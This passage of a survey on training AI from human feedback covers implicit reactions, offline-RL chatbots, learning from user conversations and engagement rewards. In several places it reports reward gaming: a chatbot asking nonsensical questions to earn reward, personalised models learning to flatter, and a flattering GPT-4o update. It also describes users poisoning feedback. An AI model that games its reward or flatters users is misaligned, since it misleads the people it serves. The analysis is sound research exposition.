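where φ measures how good the belief is. If φ is the probability given to the student's true type and γ is 0.9, a truthful yes earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31. A question that reveals nothing costs 0.05.

This form of reward avoids the dog's loop. After discounting, each γφ(new b) cancels against the next turn's −φ(old b), so over an endless conversation only −φ(first b) remains. The model's actions can't change that term, so in theory the best policy is the same as it would be without the bonus, though training may reach it sooner. If the conversation ends after T turns, γᵀφ(last b) is also left over. Unless the designer sets this term to zero, training also rewards the model for the information it has about the user at the end, whether or not that information helps.

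Wan and colleagues tested the method on teaching, where students had different learning styles, and on exercise advice, where the right plan depended on facts such as age, personality and injuries. They report that, over whole conversations, it was better than RLHF at getting this information from users and adapting to it. Language models played the users, so the result does not show whether real people would welcome the questions or answer them truthfully.

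### What personalising can cost

A shared reward model dilutes any one person's preferences, which sometimes protects that person. If somebody consistently prefers answers that agree with them, an accurate personal reward model will favour agreement, and the policy will learn to flatter that user more than it flatters others. In Poddar and colleagues' tests, one type of simulated user chooses the more helpful answer and another the more honest one, and the method treats both preferences as equally valid. A chatbot trained this way would get less reward for being honest with the first type of user. Developers would have to decide which qualities users may change and hold the rest constant for everyone.

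The estimate of the user can also be wrong. Poddar and colleagues' method assumes that a person's few answers represent that person accurately, but a careless answer, or someone else using the account, could give the policy the wrong z. In the tax example, if the encoder wrongly classifies an expert as a beginner, the expert gets an answer worth −5, while the shared model's answer was worth −1.

The curiosity reward adds a privacy risk, because it encourages the model to learn about people and has no term for how disclosure might harm them. An exercise adviser needs to know about an injured knee, but the same reward could lead a general-purpose chatbot to ask about health, beliefs or loneliness whenever the answers would help it predict the user. Wan and colleagues suggest that encouraging people to share personal ideas can make a conversation more engaging and enjoyable. However, a model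 that knows what a person enjoys or worries about can also influence them more easily.

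## Can an agent learn from a person's reactions instead of ratings?

*Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) reports that people who teach robots give less feedback as training goes on, because they get bored or tired, and that they give more praise than punishment. Implicit feedback, such as a smile, a frown or a curt answer, is far more plentiful than ratings, but researchers have had to rely on ratings, payments or their own judgement to work out what each reaction means.

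### From touch to brain activity

Akalin and Loutfi surveyed experiments in which physical robots learned by interacting with people. The robots drew on many kinds of signal:

| Robot's task | Signal | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIBO, a robot dog, chose whether to bark or play | Touch | Positive for a caress, negative for a tap |
| Reeti told jokes | Laughs and smiles | Their average from the punchline onwards |
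| Reeti told stories | Body movement | Change in the listener's estimated engagement |
| A robot summarised scientific documents | Facial expression | 1 for like, 0 for neutral, −1 for dislike |
| Tega practised language with children | Facial expression and progress | Weighted sum of engagement and learning gains |
| Reeti gave advice on nutrition | The drink the person chose | Based on its calories and quantity |

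Tapping a robot dog is as deliberate as pressing a button, so it counts as explicit feedback. The choice of drink shows whether the advice worked, though it isn't an opinion of the robot. Tega's reward combined a reaction with a result, so a robot that held a child's attention without teaching anything would have earned less than one that did both.

An agent can also learn from a person's brain activity. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) decoded people's neural responses and used them to reward a simulated robot arm for moving objects around obstacles. The arm did significantly better than one trained with a sparse reward, and about as well as one trained with a dense reward.

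### Drawings that made people smile

*Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) used people's facial expressions to improve Sketch RNN, a network that draws common objects stroke by stroke. Sketch RNN turns a list of 128 numbers into a drawing, and different lists produce different cats, crabs or rhinoceroses. People viewed the drawings on a website while their webcams filmed their faces. Another network estimated how much amusement, contentment, sadness or concentration each face showed, compared with that person's average expression.

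A pilot study with seven people and 30 drawings showed which expressions went with liking a drawing. Contentment and amusement rose with the viewers' ratings (correlations of 0.58 and 0.55). Sadness and concentration, which the researchers associate with frowning, fell as ratings rose.

The team then recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 drawings. One network learned to predict the reactions from the 128 numbers, and a second learned to alter random lists of numbers to improve the predicted reaction. The two networks play much the same roles as the reward model and the policy in RLHF, but this is not reinforcement learning, since no policy collects reward over time.

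In a double-blind test with 76 viewers, the new model's drawings produced significantly more amusement and less sadness than the original model's. In a second test, 79 people compared pairs of drawings and preferred the new model's 62 per cent of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770). Each person made many choices, so the choices are not independent and the evidence is weaker than the raw count makes it look. The study shows that faces carry useful information about what people like, but not that they are a better source than ratings, because the team did not train a model on ratings for comparison.

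Some of the smiles had nothing to do with the drawings' quality. People smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures, or at their own face on the screen, and one smiled broadly at a scribble. Viewers also looked sadder as they saw more drawings during a session. Comparing each face with the person's average corrects for someone who always looks stern, but not for someone who is getting bored.

### Working out what a face is reacting to

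Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, wanted to learn what facial reactions mean from events known to be good or bad for the viewer, so they tied participants' pay to the earnings of a simulated taxi. Seventeen participants, mostly computer science students, each watched the taxi for three episodes. It earned $6 for picking up a passenger, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers handed out the pay in poker chips to make the gains and losses feel real. Participants knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but not that an agent would learn from them. The taxi often headed for the wrong kind of object, which gave participants plenty to react to.

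A network then learned to predict the reward from a short stretch of head movements and facial muscle activity. Its input included nothing about the game, so in principle it could also be used to interpret reactions to other tasks.

The program combined these predictions using Bayes' rule. Suppose that the taxi hits an unknown type of object and the network, judging by the viewer's face, gives a 60 per cent chance that the object is worth +6, a 25 per cent chance that it is worth −1 and a 15 per cent chance that it is worth −5. If all three were equally likely beforehand, a second reaction just like the first raises the probability of +6 to

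0.6² / (0.6² + 0.25² + 0.15²) = 0.81

Several ambiguous facial expressions can therefore together give a fairly clear answer, as long as their errors are independent. If a viewer habitually smiles at crashes, more of that viewer's reactions will make the program more confident in the wrong answer.

On episodes not used in training, the network ranked the three types of object significantly better than chance. The task is hard even for people. Six of the researchers tried it using videos of the participants' faces and a version of the game that disguised the objects, and only one did significantly better than chance. In a live test, the taxi changed its behaviour as a new viewer watched, and in nine of ten sessions it earned more than a random policy would have. However, these viewers were the researchers' friends, who took part unpaid from home during the COVID-19 pandemic.

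The researchers then adapted the network to judge a robot arm that sorted cans for recycling. The network's ranking of eight recorded attempts had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The viewers were 14 of the original participants, so this is evidence that the method transfers to a new task, but it doesn't show whether the method transfers to new people.

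Smiles were common in the recordings but had no strong connection with either good or bad events, although several earlier studies had treated every smile as approval. Nods and frowns were more informative. A single gesture did little to distinguish a $1 loss from a $5 loss. Reactions tended to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event, when the viewer could see it coming, to 3.6 seconds after. TAMER had assumed a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for deliberate key presses.

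Cui and colleagues also tried to predict each action's advantage, which COACH assumes a trainer's feedback expresses, but the network did no better than guessing the average. They suspect that a face looks almost the same from one moment to the next even when the advantage has changed.

### Learning from old conversations

In 2019, Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots that learned only from text. The team first built more than 40 chatbots with different designs, trained them on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, and put them online for several months. They then used the 14,232 exchanges people had with these chatbots for *offline reinforcement learning*, or learning from a fixed set of past interactions without trying new actions. Developers can test a chatbot trained offline before they release it, whereas one that learns live may pick up bad behaviour from its users.

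The reward was a weighted sum of seven parts, with weights between 0.12 and 0.16:

- *Sentiment:* a network trained to predict the emojis in tweets estimated how positive the person's reply was.
- *Improving sentiment:* the most positive moment of the conversation came after the most negative one.
- *Laughter:* the number of times "ha" appeared in the reply.
- *Words elicited:* the length of the reply.
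- *Conversation length:* turn n of a conversation with N turns earned γᴺ⁻ⁿ × N.
- *Similarity:* the chatbot's answer was close in meaning to what the person had written.
- *Questions:* the chatbot earned 0.5 for using a question word and 0.5 for a question mark.

Oddly, the formula for conversation length gives the remarks made just before the person left most of the credit for keeping the person talking. With the study's discount factor of 0.5, turn 9 of a ten-turn conversation earns 5 and turn 5 earns only 0.3.

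The question reward had the largest weight of the seven rewards, and the chatbot trained without a KL penalty exploited it by asking a nonsensical question every turn. With the penalty, however, a chatbot trained only on the question reward received the second-highest rating of the eight that each learned from a single reward.

### Why untried words look promising

Q-learning is prone to such nonsense when it works from a fixed record. It trains the value of each word towards

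r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over every word that could come next. Suppose that three possible next words are each really worth 2, but the network estimates them at 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The maximum is 2.5, so the target is too high even though the errors average zero. Half of this error then passes to the word before, because γ is 0.5.

An agent that can experiment corrects the mistake by trying the overrated word and getting less reward than it expected, but an offline agent can't try the word, so the mistake remains. Its estimates are also least reliable for words that rarely or never appear in the record, and in a record this small, most words are missing from most contexts. Training therefore pushes the chatbot towards the words it has the least evidence about.

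One remedy was to take the lowest of several estimates. *Dropout* switches off a random selection of the network's units, so running the network five times gives five estimates, which can differ. For a familiar word these might be 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and for an untried one 0.5, 3.5, 2.0, 4.0 and 1.0. The untried word has the higher average, 2.2 against 1.98, but its lowest estimate is 0.5 against 1.9, so the chatbot is more likely to choose the familiar word when it uses the lowest estimate.

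The KL penalty instead limits how much an overestimate can change the policy. In the Ψ-learning version of the algorithm, the ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each word by exp(value / c). The study set c to 2, so overestimating a word's value by 2 points makes the word about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. A word with a one in 10,000 chance under the reference model would still be rare. Ψ-learning also replaces the maximum with a soft average weighted by the reference model's probabilities, which reduces the effect of any one inflated estimate.

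Most of the improvement came from the KL penalty. Ninety paid workers chatted with the bots and submitted 718 sets of ratings. Each set scored a bot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total between 5 and 35. Plain Q-learning scored 11.91, and adding the dropout estimates gave 11.07. The chatbots with the KL penalty scored between 13.98 and 14.67, significantly better as a group than those without it.

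The ideal policy in RLHF has the same form, with β in place of c, but the penalty guards against a different error. A language model in RLHF can usually try new answers during training, but the reward model may score unfamiliar ones wrongly. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, where the scores are more likely to be accurate. Jaques and colleagues claimed that using a KL penalty with a pretrained model was new for offline learning. They cite a 2017 paper, also led by Jaques, that had already used this combination to fine-tune models that generate sequences.

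### Warmer reactions, lower ratings

The team also trained chatbots on one reward at a time. The one trained on the person's sentiment scored 15.40, and the one trained on upvotes and downvotes scored 13.00. The researchers concluded that learning from reactions scales better than learning from votes, because people had voted too rarely to give a good training signal.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, reprinted these scores with 95 per cent confidence intervals and ran a new test. For the new test, they started from a simpler model, trained on 45,179 exchanges, and collected 600 sets of ratings from 80 workers.

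| Training | 2019 test | 2020 test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 |
| Person's sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| Votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
| Laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Combined reward, Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 11.30 ± 1.63 |
| Combined reward, plain Q-learning | 11.91 ± 1.58 | 8.70 ± 0.97 |

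In the 2019 test, the intervals for sentiment (13.91 to 16.89) and votes (11.35 to 14.65) overlap, which doesn't rule out a real difference. If the two sets of ratings were independent, the gap of 2.40 would have a margin of about 2.2, so it would just exclude zero. But sentiment was the best of the seven rewards that the team could have compared with votes, and the best of seven will often look good by chance. The result is suggestive at most, and the advantage disappeared in 2020. The later paper still says that implicit signals outperformed votes and that sentiment produced the highest-quality bot. On the single question about quality, however, sentiment scored 2.60 and votes 2.53, with margins of about 0.5.

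More importantly, a footnote in the 2019 paper reports that the trained chatbots drew more positive reactions than the starting model but not higher ratings. Figures published in 2020 show that their ratings were lower. The starting model beat the sentiment chatbot by 3.19 points, a larger gap than the one between the sentiment and votes chatbots.

The conflict was sharper in the 2020 test. The chatbot trained with Ψ-learning on the combined reward drew the warmest reactions of those compared, 0.25 standard deviations above average, while the starting model was slightly below average. Yet people rated the trained chatbot almost 5 points lower than the starting model.

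The researchers blame the small amount of data and rewards that did not cover everything that makes a conversation good. Diversity dropped the most, from 4.05 for the starting model to 2.30 for this chatbot. They suspect that the trained chatbots had settled on the narrow range of remarks that earned high rewards in the recorded conversations. A chatbot that repeats a compliment may get a friendly answer every time, so its total reward keeps rising when each reply is scored separately, but a person rating the whole conversation may mark it down for repetition.

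The team had chosen the rewards for the 2020 test more carefully, by calculating 30 measures and keeping those that were higher for replies people had upvoted. Conversation length, which had been part of the 2019 reward, failed this check. Votes were too rare to train a good chatbot, but they helped the team choose which reactions to use. The reactions that passed still did not lead to better ratings.

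### What a reaction measures

A program can misread a person's expression. *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (Kingsford, 2022) combines programs that recognise emotion in faces and voices into a general-purpose reward for robots. The face program classified 69 per cent of test images correctly, but the three voice programs were correct only 33 or 34 per cent of the time on unfamiliar speakers. On 437 short video clips, the combined reward had a correlation of 0.49 with a person's judgement of how desirable it would be for a robot to cause the scene. It often misclassified excitement as fear or anger, so a robot trained on it might learn to avoid lively conversations.

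Culture affects how people express emotion and how well programs recognize it. Kingsford used only simple facial expressions because he thought the more complex ones were likely to be learned and to vary between cultures. He attributes the voice programs' poor results partly to recordings of actors from similar backgrounds. The chatbot experiments relied on online workers in the United States, and Jaques and colleagues recommend collecting conversations from a more representative group before anyone deploys a system trained this way.

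A person's mood is less of a problem if it has nothing to do with the agent. Some people arrive cheerful and others annoyed, but these differences should average out over many conversations, just as credit for words that don't affect the reward averages out in a policy gradient. They slow learning without biasing it.

Politeness does push training in a particular direction, because an agent can learn what triggers polite replies. In one published conversation, the chatbot apologised for no reason and the person answered, "don't be sorry, you did a good job." In another, a user thanked the chatbot for a string of broken phrases. A sentiment score would probably count both replies as positive, although the first was reassurance and the second was good manners. Jaques and colleagues had argued in the sketching study that an AI motivated by the satisfaction people express would be less likely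 to act against human interests. That depends on how closely what people express matches what they feel, and the chatbot ratings suggest that the two can differ even when nobody intends to deceive.

People may also change their reactions if they know that an agent is learning from them. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could do this to manipulate a robot, such as one moving through a busy hospital while trying to stay out of the way. Kingsford recommends that participants in experiments not know that anyone is observing their responses. Outside the laboratory, secrecy would create another danger. Cui and colleagues describe how a company could record people's faces without consent and use their reactions to make its advertising or political messages more persuasive.

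## Can a language model be trained on conversations with its users?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise a report, receives two pages, and replies, "no, I meant the shorter version". The chatbots of 2019 could have learned little from this, because their rewards measured the length and tone of the user's reply rather than what the user wanted. A current language model can interpret the complaint, which gives a developer more ways to use it. The developer can mark the two-page answer down, have the model rewrite it, record that this user likes short answers, or work out which words in the answer the complaint applies to.

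### A mark for each answer

*WildReward* turns such replies into grades. The data come from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Jin and colleagues also used. A language model sorted the users' messages into five grades, one of them neutral. In a sample, about 82 per cent of messages gave no explicit verdict. The researchers dropped the neutral messages, which left about 186,000 answers graded 1 (the user rejects the answer), 2 (corrects an error), 3 (builds on the answer) or 4 (is clearly satisfied). The request for a shorter version would probably give the summary a grade of 2.

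For each answer, the reward model estimates the chance that its grade y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The score is

R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

so probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 give 2.4. The Bradley–Terry model fits only the difference between two answers, whereas these scores are meant to be comparable across different prompts.

The researchers compared their 8-billion-parameter version with eight conventional reward models. It scored highest on a test of whether a reward model prefers correct answers to stylish ones, with 69.7 per cent against 62.8 for the next best. On RewardBench, a general test, seven of the eight beat it. When the researchers used it to train Llama 3.1 8B, the model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 after training with a conventional reward model. Answer keys, automatic checks and other language models produced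 these scores, so they don't measure what people thought of the answers.

### A rewrite of the answer

Jin and colleagues' Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction also uses the content of the complaint. In the first method, *user-guided rewrites*, the model being trained (Llama 3.1 8B) rewrites the answer to address the complaint. An existing reward model scores both versions, and the program discards the rewrite if it scores lower. A second filter removes other poor-quality data.

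To favour the rewrite over the original, the researchers use *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which shortens RLHF. Rearranging the formula for RLHF's ideal policy gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the constant. For a rewrite y⁺ and an original y⁻, the loss becomes

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

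where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training can reduce this loss by adjusting the policy directly, without fitting a reward model first.

The prompt x is the original request, "summarise this report", without the complaint that followed, so the model learns to keep the summary short without being told to. This saves users who want a short summary from sending a second message, but other users may want two pages.

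### A record of what the user likes

Users' preferences often differ. Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 36 per cent seemed to want concise answers and 50 per cent expansive ones. The researchers therefore add a *persona* to the prompt, a short description of the user's tastes that a language model writes from past conversations. The model being trained can then learn to give concise answers to users who prefer them.

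The second method, *user-based rewards*, also learns from requests where the user didn't complain about the answer. The model writes 64 answers to each request, a reward model scores them using the persona, and DPO trains the model on the best and worst answers.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Judged for a particular user | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
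| Rewrites made without the feedback | 47.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| User-guided rewrites | 54.9 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards without a persona | 48.4 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| User-based rewards | 52.5 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Language models judged the answers in every column. The first column shows the trained model's win rate against ChatGPT's original answers, as judged by OpenAI's o3 given each user's history. The other columns use standard sets of questions that aren't tied to a particular user.

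On the user-based test (first column), rewrites made without the user's feedback account for more than two-thirds of the improvement. Using the feedback added another 7.6 points on that test, but only 0.5 and 1.2 points on the standard questions. The filters mattered more than the feedback, since without them user-guided rewrites gained 2.5 points on the user-based test instead of about 23. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the existing reward model's judgement of which answers are good.

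Ten people also judged 50 answers each, and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of the time. They did not compare user-guided rewrites with rewrites made without feedback, so their judgments don't show that the users' feedback helped. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the team kept the users' messages but replaced the answers between them with new ones written by Llama, so a complaint about length may follow an answer that the user never saw.

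The researchers also tested corrections in mathematics, using simulated users who pointed to a faulty step without supplying the right one. Training on the rewrites raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. Answers on these benchmarks were either right or wrong, so the scores did not depend on a judge's preferences.

### A signal for each word

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite, the reward model and the sorting of messages. Their program calculates how probable the model finds each token of the original answer, given the conversation x. It then adds the user's reply o to the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer, and calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again. The advantage of token yᵢ is

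Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

and it takes the place of Gₜ − b in the policy gradient.

Suppose the two-page summary finishes one paragraph and starts another. The model originally gave the first word of the new paragraph a probability of 0.8, but gives it only 0.1 once the complaint is in the prompt. The word's advantage is ln(0.1 / 0.8), or −2.08, so training makes it less likely. A name in the first paragraph that is equally probable with and without the complaint has an advantage of zero. A single low score for the whole summary would have penalized the name too.

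The researchers call this *self-distillation*. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the same model plays both roles, but only the teacher has the reply in its prompt. The program holds the teacher's probabilities fixed during each update.

The label on the reply matters because the method needs the model to treat the reply as an instruction. If the model treated it purely as evidence, a complaint about length would make the long answer more probable, because by Bayes' rule the complaint is evidence that the answer was long. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that when the model treats the reply as an instruction, the signal corresponds to the user's hidden reward, but only under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model uses their replies.

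They trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and it gained 0.8 to 2.5 points on four other measures. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. When they instead trained Qwen3-4B to imitate ChatGPT's recorded answers, its AlpacaEval score halved, so the gains did not come from copying ChatGPT. These comparisons do not show whether self-distillation works better than rewriting.

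Most follow-up messages are not corrections, and the method handles them fairly well. In one example, the user asks for an email and then asks, "What is 27*4?", and the advantages are close to zero throughout the email.

The team also tested whether a model could adapt to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85 per cent of the time. When the user's preferences were reversed, the model soon changed back. Another language model both simulated the user and judged the results, and real people are unlikely to state their preferences so consistently.

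### Why corrections can make answers worse

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) obtained much less encouraging results in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection in which people were mostly testing chatbots. They selected conversations in which a user had complained, and had GPT-4o-mini answer the original request both with and without seeing the complaint. They then fine-tuned two smaller models on 20,000 of these answers, repeated each training run five times, and had GPT-4 score the results.

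| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral 7B, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna 7B, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral 7B, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results in three of four cases on MT-Bench, whose questions average 92 tokens, but worsened them in every case on WildBench, where questions average 499 tokens. Vicuna ended below the 26.0 it had scored before any fine-tuning.

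Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints may help only with easier tasks. They also suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess what users want, which is unhelpful when users have already said what they want. The second explanation seems more convincing because it follows from how the training data are built. For example, a model that has learned to shorten summaries without being asked will disappoint a user whose prompt lists eight points to cover.

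The results also conflict less than they appear to. In Jin and colleagues' work, the content of feedback made a clear difference only when the judge evaluated responses by what a particular user would want. Kleine Buening and colleagues found a similar weakness when they replaced the selected conversations with random ones. Qwen3-8B still improved on AlpacaEval, but its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

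The rest of the difference probably comes from method. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that scored below the original, and lost most of the gain when they removed their filters. They also gave the model a persona and trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which worked better than fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on the new answers without a persona. The model they used to rewrite answers was also stronger than many of the chatbots users had complained about, so it may not have made the same mistakes even without seeing the complaints. GPT-4o-mini answered with and without the complaint, and a reward model that had the complaint in its input scored the answer that used it higher only 44 to 48 per cent of the time.

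Some of the "complaints" may not have been complaints. On conversations that the researchers had labelled by hand, 61 per cent of what GPT-4o-mini flagged as feedback really was feedback, and it found only 36 per cent of all the feedback.

### Learning every night

All these methods were tested mainly on fixed records. Jin and colleagues at Meta expect major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how this kind of learning might go wrong, using models small enough to run on a phone.

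In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 purchases a day in a simulated online shop. Each night, the program trained a small set of added weights on the attempts judged successful. When those judgments were based on the true outcome, the model's score rose from about 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts and could see the user's comments, the score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

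Kongsilp then used a separate judge, a model that read only the request and the user's reaction and never changed during a run. The simulated users now behaved more like people, and were polite even when the model failed to help. One ended an unsuccessful session with "thank you so much for trying to help me!", and the judge gave the attempt full marks. In three of the five runs, the model learned from such thanks on the first night, and its score fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered.

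A redesigned judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0 per cent of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8 per cent. With this judge, four of five runs stayed close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22. At least 90 per cent of their lessons were correct, but there were only about two a day, compared with about 20 in the true-outcome runs. Kongsilp does not know whether having so few lessons caused the decline.

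Interpreting users' reactions more accurately can't help when the users are mistaken. In a customer-service simulation, customers could not see the database that showed whether the agent had done what they asked, so they sincerely thanked it even for failures. Of the attempts it learned from, 80 per cent had failed. After training, the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23 to 4 per cent. It also fell to 13 per cent when attempts were judged by their true outcome, so mistaken thanks explain only part of the loss.

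Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, runs with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (correlation −0.81). This is partly circular, since a model that has collapsed can only produce failures. The first night gives better evidence, because every run starts from about the same level. Among the runs with the separate judge, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and that run had never learned anything.

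These were very small models, and in the shop they mostly learned to complete a purchase rather than to choose better products. Training may do less damage to larger models. Kongsilp proposes learning from what users do, such as returning a product or editing a text, because people don't do these things out of politeness. For a coding tool, an obvious signal is whether the programmer accepts a suggestion. Accepted code can still contain a bug, so the programmer's later edits may be more informative.

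### Rewarding people for staying

The easiest user action to record is continuing the conversation. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues used this signal in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), working with the app of Chai Research, whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They trained reward models to predict whether the user would continue the conversation, whether the user would accept an answer without asking for another version, or both. The chatbot wrote several candidate answers, normally four, and showed the one with the highest score. Its weights never changed, so this was not yet reinforcement learning, though the team presented it as a first step.

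| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model, measured in separate groups of new users. The reward that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern in records of the chatbot Zo, where users with the longest sessions tended to have fewer of them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that "engagement" covers at least two different things, how long people talk and how often they return.

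Irvine and colleagues assume that people who stay longer and return more often are enjoying themselves. They did not measure whether the conversations left users happier or lonelier, or what users would otherwise have done with the time. Conversation length also depends on things other than quality. For example, an extra second of delay shortened conversations by about 3 per cent.

The reward is also biased against the last answers of every conversation, which count as failures because the user left soon afterwards. An answer that solves the user's problem, or a friendly goodnight, so counts against the chatbot. Asking people for their opinion doesn't remove the danger of rewarding the wrong answers, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

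### Consent and poisoned feedback

WildChat's users received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their conversations. People who use an ordinary product may not expect their complaints to become training data, and building a persona goes further because it compiles their habits into a profile. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on conversations may leak private information. Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency, consent and rules on how companies use the data. Kongsilp envisages training on the user's own device, which would at least keep the conversations there.

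Users can also steer training deliberately. Liu and colleagues found users praising chatbots for answering requests the chatbots should have refused, often to encourage more such answers. Self-distillation cannot distinguish this encouragement from honest feedback, though Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply.

A few hundred targeted complaints from users could presumably push a reward model towards either harmful answers or needless refusals. Some users in the *WildReward* data had complained when ChatGPT rightly refused a request, and the researchers corrected about 572 of the resulting labels, or 0.3 per cent of the data. In their 4-billion-parameter reward model, the correction raised the rate of preferring a proper refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent. On harmless requests, it also lowered the rate of preferring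 a helpful answer to a refusal from 97 to 72 per cent, a drop the paper does not discuss.

If a model adapts separately to each person, an attacker mostly damages their own copy, whereas an attack on a shared model affects everyone. Limiting how much data any one user contributes would make an attack harder, though an attacker with many accounts could still get round the limit. It might also improve the model, since Jin and colleagues got better results with data from 1,268 users than with the same amount of data from ten.

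## How can an agent learn to work with people it has never met?

Unlike a model trained on its users' conversations, a robot that shares a kitchen with a new colleague has no record of how that person behaves, but it still has to avoid getting in the way on the first day. Researchers use the term *zero-shot coordination* for cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without any practice together. The obvious way to prepare is *self-play*, in which an agent trains alongside copies of itself and needs no human data. Self-play has produced experts at Go and StarCraft, but it works badly when the partner is a person.

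### Passing on the left

Suppose that two agents meet in a corridor. If both keep to their own left, or both to their own right, they get past each other and score 1. Otherwise they collide and score 0. An agent that goes left with probability p and trains with a copy of itself scores on average

p² + (1 − p)²

This is 0.5 when p is 0.5, rises to 0.52 when p is 0.6, and reaches 1 when p is 1. Training therefore amplifies any slight lean to the left or right in the agent's random starting weights until the agent always goes that way. Every training run ends with a perfect score, but about half the runs produce agents that pass on the left and half produce agents that pass on the right. An agent that always passes on the left scores 0 with a partner who passes on the right. It hasn't learned to switch sides, because by the end of training its copy never went right.

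*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why competitive games hide the weakness of an agent that expects perfect play from others. In a competitive game, such an agent might choose a move that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 if the opponent blunders. In a cooperative game, it might choose a move that earns both players 8 if the partner responds perfectly but only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

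### A kitchen for two

To measure the problem, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns both of them 20 points. There are five kitchens:

- *Cramped Room* is so small that the cooks easily bump into each other.
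- *Asymmetric Advantages* gives each cook a shorter route to different parts of the job.
- *Coordination Ring* is a narrow loop, where the cooks block each other unless they go round in the same direction.
- *Forced Coordination* puts the cooks in separate rooms, so one has to pass ingredients to the other.
- *Counter Circuit* is a longer loop, where handing onions across the central counter is quicker than carrying them round.

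The researchers recorded 12 to 17 long games played by pairs of people in each kitchen. They used half the data to train a network to imitate human players, and the other half to train a second imitator for testing. One agent began with self-play and gradually switched to playing with the first imitator. They compared it with self-play agents and with agents from *population-based training*, where several agents train together and copies of the best replace the worst.

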